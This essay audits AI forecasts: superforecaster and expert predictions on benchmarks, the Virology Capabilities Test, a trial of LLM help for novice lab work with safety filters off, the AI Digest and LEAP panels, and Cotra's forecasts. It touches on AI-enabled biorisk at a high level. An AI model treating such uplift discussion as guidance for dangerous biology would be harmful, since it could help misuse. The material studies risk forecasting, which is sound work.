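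The mixture of subjects may also have hidden a relationship. A participant who expected rapid technological change in general would have scored well on AI benchmarks and poorly on hydrogen and carbon capture, and so ranked near the middle overall. Accuracy on AI questions alone would be a more relevant but even noisier measure, because there were so few outcomes and most of them depended on the same models.

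Even with more data, being late on benchmarks wouldn't show that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction. Estimates of AI risk depend on how capable AI will become, whether powerful systems would pursue goals that harm people, and whether people could stop them in time. A benchmark forecast tests only the first of these. Two people could agree on every MATH score until 2030 and still differ a hundredfold on the chance of extinction. Karger and colleagues had raised this problem of elusive proxies before the tournament began.

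The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and includes questions on Bostrom and AGI, the first publicly known advanced AI, labour-force participation in rich countries, and the share of software and information services in US economic output. These bear more directly on the long-run disagreement than a reading-comprehension score does. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

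## A virology test passed earlier than experts expected

After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more direct way of linking short-run questions to long-run risk. In a study of AI and biological weapons, it asked forecasters how much their estimate of the risk would change if AI passed a particular virology test. Most expected that AI would not pass it until after 2030. AI had passed by April 2025, a few months after they answered.

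### The survey and the test

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had a doctorate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo of the same title. Some had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, but the researchers recruited them for their knowledge of biology or biosecurity rather than AI.

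Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for a range of scenarios, including thirteen in which language models had gained a new capability. In one of these, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark of practical problems in virology laboratories.

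The VCT has 322 questions, many with images. Its makers, quoted in eWeek, say it covers "fundamental, tacit, and visual knowledge". Tacit knowledge is know-how that people usually pick up through practice and find hard to write down. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The report also describes a shorter version with 279 questions, 172 of which require images.

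OODA Loop's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that virologists with PhD-level training averaged only 22.1% on the test's questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. These scores alone don't show that AI reached the milestone, because the best of five teams should score much higher than the average individual.

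### How late the forecasts were

The researchers tested the human teams only after the survey, because the forecasts had suggested that this milestone would matter a lot. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, they found that o3 could match the top team. The forecasters had answered only two to four months before this result, yet their median date was at least five years too late. By Simon's ratio, the median was off by a factor of more than 15.

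The resolution is not fully independent, because Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who worked on the test, also co-authored the forecasting study. TIME reports that the forecasters didn't know his team was already testing AI on the VCT, so the results couldn't have influenced their answers. The wording is also slightly ambiguous. The memo describes the risk scenario as AI *matching* the top team, but labels the chart of forecast dates as showing when AI would *outperform* it. A strict grader might not accept a tie under the second wording.

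Censoring affects this survey too, because most experts expected the capabilities in it to arrive between 2030 and 2040. In 2025, an auditor could only have found forecast dates that were too late. The Forecasting Research Institute counts the VCT milestone as reached and thinks AI has probably reached another, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

A rough calculation shows how surprising the result should have been. Suppose a forecaster's median date is six years away, and she thinks the milestone is equally likely to arrive in any month if it hasn't arrived already. She should give it about a 4% chance of arriving in the first four months. If she made the same forecast for thirteen independent capabilities, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one arriving that soon and about an 8% chance of two or more. The capabilities aren't independent, and nobody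 knows whether the forecasters' probabilities followed this pattern. Still, one very early arrival out of thirteen is weaker evidence of bad calibration than the five-year error suggests.

### Why were they so late?

The forecasters may have expected slow progress or not known how good AI already was. They may also have doubted that the VCT measures practical virology skill, and answered about the skill instead of the test.

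An auditor can't tell from a forecast date alone whether the forecaster expected slow progress or didn't know how well current systems perform. Someone who thinks AI is 30 points short of the top team and gaining five points a year will say six years, and so will someone who thinks it is 60 points short and gaining ten. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a second number from each forecaster, such as an estimate of what the best system would score today.

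The forecasters' main mistake must have been about how close AI already was to passing the test, because AI had at most about four months to improve between the survey and the test. Even a forecaster who expected very rapid progress would have been wrong unless she knew that AI was already close. But a forecaster who misjudged only that starting point might have said 2027, so the very late dates suggest that many also expected slow progress or thought AI was extremely far from passing.

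Some evidence suggests that the forecasters underestimated existing systems. eWeek reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released months before the survey, did better on the VCT than most of the virologists. If so, the forecasters' mistake is easier to excuse than the 2022 survey panel's apparent ignorance of Pluribus, because they had no published VCT scores to look up, and o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024, was not on general release until April 2025.

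The forecasters may also have known a fair amount about AI but overestimated the virologists. Specialists averaged 22.1% in their own areas, which is surprisingly low. A forecaster who expected the best virologists to score 80% would have predicted a much later date for the milestone.

Lack of expertise in AI probably doesn't fully explain the late forecasts. The superforecasters gave late dates too. Epoch AI found that respondents to a 2025 survey, most of whom had worked on or studied AI, also expected OpenAI to raise its rating of biological risk later than it did.

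Doubt about the test should have led experts to forecast earlier dates. Someone who thinks the VCT is a written exam that measures little about laboratory work has no reason to expect it to be especially hard for AI, and should barely change her risk estimate when AI passes. The median expert gave a late date and a fivefold increase in risk, which fits poorly with that kind of doubt.

Those answers do fit a different mistake. A forecaster who read "matches a top team of virologists" and pictured an AI system as useful as a top virologist in a real laboratory would have given both a late date and a large increase in risk. Group medians can't show how common this misreading was, because the people who gave the latest dates may not be the ones who raised their risk estimates the most. The misreading would be more plausible if individual answers showed that they were largely the same people.

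### What the forecasters' own numbers imply

The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. Expected deaths would therefore rise from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500. The superforecasters gave similar estimates of the risk.

The two estimates also have to fit together. Write m for the chance that AI reaches the milestone in time, and r for the risk if it doesn't. Then

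0.3% = m × 1.5% + (1 − m) × r

Since r can't be negative, m can't be more than 20%. If m is 10%, r has to be about 0.17%. A forecaster who held both median estimates therefore had to think the milestone probably wouldn't arrive soon, which agrees with the late dates. Once it arrives, m is 1 and the formula gives 1.5%.

Conditional forecasts are useful for an audit because an auditor can check within months whether forecasters who said "1.5% if this happens" raise their estimates when it happens. Grading the 0.3% directly could take a very long time. Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3% gives about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5% gives about 14%, so a decade without an epidemic would favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1.

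The check tests consistency and can't show that 1.5% is correct. If the experts misjudged the date by at least five years, they may also have misjudged how dangerous the milestone would be. A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of the milestone itself. A forecaster who imagined AI passing the VCT by early 2026 may have imagined AI advancing quickly in everything else too, and part of the extra risk may come from that wider progress.

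The question also supposed that AI would reach this result in the first quarter of 2026, but it did so about a year earlier. This arguably raises the 2028 risk, because AI has longer to improve and people have longer to misuse it. But a forecaster may conclude from the early result that the test was easier than she thought, and could then reasonably settle on less than 1.5%. An auditor should ask her what she learned that she couldn't have said beforehand. Unless she can name something, her explanation is too much like the AI effect, in which people discount an achievement once AI has managed it.

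The best check would be to ask the same experts again, which the Forecasting Research Institute planned to do, according to TIME. The closest substitute is a survey reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. It polled 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025, months after o3's result. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier group's estimate before the milestone, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The question was slightly broader than the earlier one because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have pushed the estimates up.

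Forecasters as a whole therefore don't seem to have moved to 1.5%, but the two samples are different, so this doesn't show that anyone contradicted an earlier answer. Some of the second group may not have known about o3's result, and others may never have thought it important. They may also have expected safeguards to work. In the earlier study, the median expert thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That estimate was for a separate scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, so it doesn't apply directly to the VCT milestone.

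### A written test and a real laboratory

Passing a written test does not show that a model can do laboratory work or help somebody else do it. SecureBio makes this point about its own work in *2025 in Review*, which calls it "an open question" how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial to test whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the laboratory work of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The models included o3, which had matched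 the top team of virologists a few months earlier. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

Hong and colleagues' preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this measure, a model that did as well as top virologists on a written test gave novices no detectable help.

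The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

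Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write the VCT's questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the models, although people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone.

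The trial weakens the case for a large increase in risk from novices using mid-2025 models. It is less informative about later models and about people with some training, who are better able to judge a model's answers. It also did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which novices would have to do in real life.

### The forecasters overestimated the help

Before the results came in, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict what share of participants would complete the three core tasks.

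| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of the whole sample | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction from the VCT dates. A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes among the people with language models, but there were four. The forecast that language models would roughly double the success rate is harder to reject, because the trial's 95% range for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes a doubling. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, and probably overestimated how much AI would help.

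The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, even when AI was not involved. They may have forgotten how hard their own work is for a beginner. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

Sixty-five people answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

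Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their estimates. If 25% of the novices with language models succeeded, against 5% of those without them, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. The earlier experts gave an estimate more than twice as high, 1.5%, for a model reaching a certain score on a written test, even though a fivefold improvement in the laboratory is much more direct evidence of danger. Either the two groups disagree a great deal, or many of the earlier experts had read the VCT milestone as a claim about laboratory ability.

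The forecasters don't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast of the success rate with language models is 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for a repeat in 2030.

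## Forecast panels of 2025 and 2026

The biosecurity forecasters thought AI would take much longer to pass a virology test than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. With so few results, it's hard to say which error is more typical. Newer panels have asked larger groups more questions, many with deadlines only a year or two away.

### The AI Digest survey

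Around the end of 2024, Sage invited readers of its publication, the AI Digest, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the 421 responses with the organisers, found that the respondents were mostly junior. Although 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, four in five of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the AI Impacts panel's answer that winter was 2042.

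| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
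| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024 sharply raised two starting values while people were answering. The OSWorld outcome was 66.3% when Epoch AI wrote its analysis, so the interval figure in that row may be slightly out of date.

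The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the two that look almost perfect were partly lucky. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The pooled median was 40% because these errors largely cancelled out. On RE-Bench, where 1 is the score of a strong human solution, the outcome comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and an untested model might have scored higher. A few respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the maximum the tasks allow.

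The biggest benchmark miss was on Cybench. Judging by the written reasons, many respondents didn't extend the recent trend and said only that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because it would bring them more scrutiny. These respondents were forecasting what companies would report, so their low numbers don't necessarily mean they expected slow progress. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%, as scores on other benchmarks had. The scores stopped near 81%, and Epoch AI has no good explanation for why.

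Revenue was the largest miss, and a stale baseline accounts for about half of it. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the current figure, but the OpenAI part of that dated from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, but it multiplied by nearly 4.8. Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue (the latest month times twelve) with the total for the year, but of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly used the annualized figure and only two clearly used the total.

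Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy, and all three ratings went up. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Many of those who doubted the weapons rating would rise argued that AI would not invent a new kind of threat. But they misjudged another way a model could meet OpenAI's criteria, which was by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. The rating is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, which is weaker evidence of real help than a laboratory trial.

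### Why short and long timelines scored alike

People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 averaged −0.01 on the benchmark questions, against 0.06 for everyone else (higher is better). The difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2 (p = 0.39 for the difference).

In this survey, people with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. This probably gained them little accuracy because the outcomes fell on both sides of the medians. High forecasts were more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. In some prominent disputes about timelines, by contrast, the two sides expect similar scores and disagree only about what benchmarks mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades partly because he thinks benchmarks are a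 poor guide to general ability.

The sample also contained very few sceptics, since 90% of respondents expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2040. Someone who expects this by 2029 and someone who expects it by 2035 may give forecasts of next year's benchmark scores that differ by only a few points. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the equal results about which group has the better timeline.

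### Intervals that can't all be right

A little over a third of the AI Digest respondents added 80% intervals to their forecasts. Averaged over the seven questions in the table, 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. Seven outcomes are too few to show that these respondents were well calibrated. The intervals were also optional, so the people who gave them may have been more careful than the rest.

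Before any of the outcomes were known, Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, found much worse calibration among readers of his website. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) describes 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 for which he had asked readers to give 90% intervals. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible result lies inside more than half of them. At least half the respondents will therefore be wrong, although anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving "0 to 100".

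This check avoids censoring because it doesn't need an outcome, but it can't show whether the forecasts are late or early, or which individuals are overconfident. On a single question, a well-calibrated person could easily be in the wrong half, but Carlini reports the same overconfidence on every question. He thinks it affects people who expect mass unemployment as much as people who think language models are useless. His readers were forecasting two to six years ahead and the AI Digest respondents only one, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

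### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Digest survey accepted anyone who chose to take part, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

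The panelists receive a new set of questions each month. For most quantities, they give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and they explain their reasoning in writing. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so their answers are more considered than those in the AI Impacts surveys. The institute also repeats some questions to see who changes their mind.

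Murphy and colleagues collected percentiles from each person, so they could separate two sources of variation that a survey of medians would mix together. About 49% of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from individuals' own uncertainty, and 51% from disagreement between individuals. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts.

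By September 2026, AI had passed several of the panel's forecasts. In 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the main part of FrontierMath to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the record rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. AI therefore passed the experts' 2030 figure more than four years early.

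The 94% is a score on a revised version of the test that the panel was asked about. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the revision, released in June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If some of the official answers had been wrong, models would have lost marks for correct work, so the update may have raised scores somewhat. Grading the forecast strictly would also require a score on the old problems. The corrections may account for some of the four-year gap, but they seem unlikely to account for all of it.

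The experts also did worse on FrontierMath than the AI Digest's much less distinguished crowd, which forecast 40% for the end of 2025 in the winter of 2024–25. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and says that most of the panel gave lower numbers. The LEAP panelists had at least six more months of information than the crowd, and their forecasts allowed another year for AI to improve.

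In answers collected between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel's median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the question will resolve at 33% or higher, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

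That reading of the forecast is fair, but the score is imprecise. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, three in total. With five successes out of 15, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The question also counts the best result, so one lucky run or one easy set of problems can resolve it permanently. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, presumably from a different set of problems.

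### A record that rose during the survey

The panel's forecasts of the 80% time horizon were closer. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates it from software tasks. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year: 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

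On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the medians of the other two groups, with more than seven months left. The experts' forecasts implied that the record would double about every seven months. On METR's chart it doubled in 18 days, though much of the progress behind that must have come earlier. As with revenue in the AI Digest survey, the panel started from a figure that was already out of date.

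Superforecasters were no longer the most cautious group. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2037. Over nine months, they also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. This suggests that their earlier caution about AI was not a fixed habit, though it doesn't prove that they learned from their errors in the 2022 tournament.

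Forecasters can expect AI to beat a benchmark early and still have a low opinion of the benchmark. In an earlier survey, the superforecasters expected AI to beat their own 2024 score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. The experts said 2030 and the public 2033, and the institute's blog called the superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them thought the test favoured machines, because it has many questions on weather, sport and financial data and gives AI developers repeated attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in this, but the respondents' written reasons, which it quotes, support its point.

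### A question about what the panel will say

LEAP also asked panelists about AI progress in general, giving them descriptions of a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for 2030. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Critics noticed that the question had actually asked what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

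The two numbers can be very different. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 95% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to say so anyway. Her best estimate of the share is

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%

Bob thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. His best estimate is

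0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%

Ann and Bob both answer 23%, even though Bob considers rapid progress two and a half times as likely as Ann does. An auditor can't tell from that answer how likely either of them considers rapid progress.

In November 2025 the institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute reasonably asked about the panel's vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas votes can be counted and used to score the forecasts. But at least one panelist has said that he misread the question and gave his own probability, and others probably did the same. The report now describes the question correctly, but the answers still mix predictions of the vote with panelists' own probabilities for the scenario.

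The critics also complained that the slow scenario was too ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Panelists who expected less progress than this scenario describes had no option to choose. Murphy and colleagues summarised the scenario as progress stalling near current levels, which is hard to reconcile with those robots.

The panelists were similarly asked when more than half of them will *agree* that artificial general intelligence exists, supposing they do so before 2100. The median expert says 2050. This forecast includes any delay between the technology's arrival and that agreement, so a panelist who expected the technology in 2040, followed by ten years of argument about it, would also answer 2050.

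### Was almost everyone too slow?

In his review of 24 October 2026, Todd makes a much broader claim than any of these results. He argues that almost everyone, including himself, expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. He thinks superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were too optimistic, though only slightly. The outcomes of three of his LEAP forecasts fell within his intervals, and his other two forecasts, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low.

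Much of Todd's evidence comes from questions with deadlines at the end of 2026 or later. This is another case of censoring, because by October a forecast for December can already have proved too low but can't yet have proved too high. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the total was $100 billion by July. If it had been $60 billion in July, the forecast would still have been unresolved.

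The forecasts still look late after a rough correction for this. If a panel's forecasts are well centred, AI should pass about half of its medians by the deadline. Todd says AI has already passed all four of the end-of-2026 forecasts he relies on most: FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, revenue and the 80% time horizon, for which he says most people expected three hours. If the four were independent, that would happen by chance about one time in 16. They aren't independent, and Todd chose them after seeing how they turned out, so the evidence is weaker than that.

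Todd notes that most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. This appears to be LEAP's question about working hours, for which Murphy and colleagues had shown respondents a baseline of 2%. The economists who produced that baseline later revised their estimates, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1% for November 2024. Respondents therefore underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth, since they expected it to double and it grew by about 40% from the revised baseline.

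The choice of forecasts matters at least as much. *2025 in AI predictions*, one of a series of yearly audits, finds that the predictions it checked about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. Its author points out a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd's examples lean the other way because they come mostly from mathematics, programming and revenue, where the surprises were largest. He does mention that he and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

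The AI Digest survey is a better test of Todd's claim than either collection, because everyone answered the same questions and all the deadlines have passed. AI exceeded the median forecast on four of the survey's five benchmarks, but only slightly on two of them. Revenue was far higher than expected, and public concern was lower. The respondents were more optimistic than most, and their forecasts tended to be slightly late, with one large error on revenue. Todd is probably right about mathematics, hard programming problems and revenue, but "almost everyone" overstates the evidence. The panels have too few resolved questions about AI in ordinary use to show whether forecasts were late there too.

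Todd's most striking example is AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. The AI Impacts panel of December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054, later than the 2050 of the previous round, and Todd himself gave a 7% chance by December 2027. If the Navier–Stokes result stands, both forecasts were very wrong. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. That forecast would get a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though the event came about 14 years before the deadline, because the score doesn't measure how early the event came.

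### Small steps at low scores

Todd blames some of his errors on how he read benchmark scores. If a score grows by a constant factor, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. On a linear chart the first rise looks negligible, and a forecaster who sees the score at 10% and expects another two-point gain will predict 12% rather than 20%.

No score can keep doubling past 100%, so a better version of the idea uses the odds of solving a problem, s / (1 − s), where s is the score. If the odds double at regular intervals, a score that starts at 2% goes

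2 → 4 → 8 → 14 → 25 → 40 → 57 → 72 → 84 → 91

The first three steps add 12 points, and the next three add about 26. Nothing has accelerated, but someone extrapolating the score in a straight line would predict dates that are too late throughout the middle of the range. This could plausibly explain the errors on MATH in 2022 too, since the record had been only 7%.

Even a forecaster using the right scale would have had to guess the pace of progress on FrontierMath, which varied a great deal. The odds doubled about four times within weeks when o3 took the score from 2% to 24%. They then doubled only about once in 2025, and four or five times in the first nine months of 2026. These figures are rough because OpenAI measured the 24% itself and the problems changed in June. Todd says his other mistake was about pace. In early 2025 he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster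 one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, finished third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In her review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low for revenue, which she had expected to be about $17 billion. She notes that this reverses the common view that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness. Her results are therefore weak evidence against Todd's general claim, at least for someone who already expected fast progress.

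Cotra's account of her revenue miss shows how an excuse can mislead an auditor. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025. That total was very close to $17 billion, which would have made her forecast nearly perfect, and an auditor who accepted this explanation would have recorded a success. She then realised that she must have reached her forecast by multiplying the survey's baseline, which was an annualized figure. She had made a real mistake, though the stale baseline was partly to blame.

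### AI models as graders

In January 2026 Cotra published ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas she chose one task she thought AI was 80% likely to be able to do and a harder one she thought was 20% likely. By 13 August she had graded all ten on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

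| Area | Task given 80% | Cotra's verdict | Task given 20% | Cotra's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Reached | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not reached |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not reached |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not reached |
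| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably reached | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not reached |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | Reached | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The models gave different answers on whether the birthday party milestone had been reached. Fable's answer was that an AI system had probably organised a party already and that nobody had documented it. Sol's was that the milestone probably hadn't been reached, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. The word "feasible" in the AI Impacts surveys raises the same difficulty.

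Fable also accepted the four-minute film at first. When Cotra asked the models for specific examples, they found simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. An AI grader that has read many product announcements may easily mistake an advertised ability for a real one, so it makes sense to require an example for every verdict.

Fable graded more generously in both cases. Two items are far too few to show a bias, but there is an obvious conflict of interest when a model grades AI progress, especially as Fable's own success at Pokémon was part of the evidence. Using models from two companies helps only somewhat, because both may have learned from the same announcements. When they agreed about the visual novel, for example, they relied on games that sellers advertise as made almost entirely by AI. Cotra suspects that most of these games took more human work than a one-paragraph prompt. The models are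 probably more useful for finding evidence than for judging it.

Cotra used her own judgement to grade her forecast about AI writing a mathematics paper. AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that AI still couldn't explain such results well enough to write the paper. She calls the item ambiguous, but says it has been beaten "in spirit" because she was mostly thinking about the mathematics. Relaxing a forecast's wording so that an impressive achievement can count is the reverse of the AI effect.

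Cotra concludes that AI is reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted, but the ten verdicts alone don't really show this. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete five tasks by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if the pace is even. There were two clear successes, one probable success and the ambiguous paper, which is about what she should have expected. She also says she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work.

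Her numerical forecasts support her better. She had predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she already thought this was too low. She had also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December, and by Todd's figures the first two alone had reached $100 billion in July. She assumed that revenue would multiply by about 3.6 during 2026, slightly less than she had assumed for 2025, and her forecast will probably be too low again.

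## Bio Anchors, a forecasting model checked part by part

Most of the forecasters described so far gave a date or a probability with little reasoning, so an auditor can grade only the answer. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, released a forecast with its full reasoning. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when someone would develop transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Her median was in the early 2050s. She warned that the draft might contain errors and asked people not to share its graphs on social media. Nobody can grade the date yet, but researchers have since measured several of the numbers behind it.

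### From brains to a date

The model, usually called Bio Anchors, measures progress in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative system using the methods of 2020.
2. Project how many operations a developer could afford for one training run in each later year, from the money available and the price of computing.
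3. Scale that number up for better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. The scaled number is called effective computation.
4. Find the year in which effective computation reaches the requirement.

The model uses a range of possible requirements, so its result is a probability for each year. The median is the year in which that probability reaches 50%.

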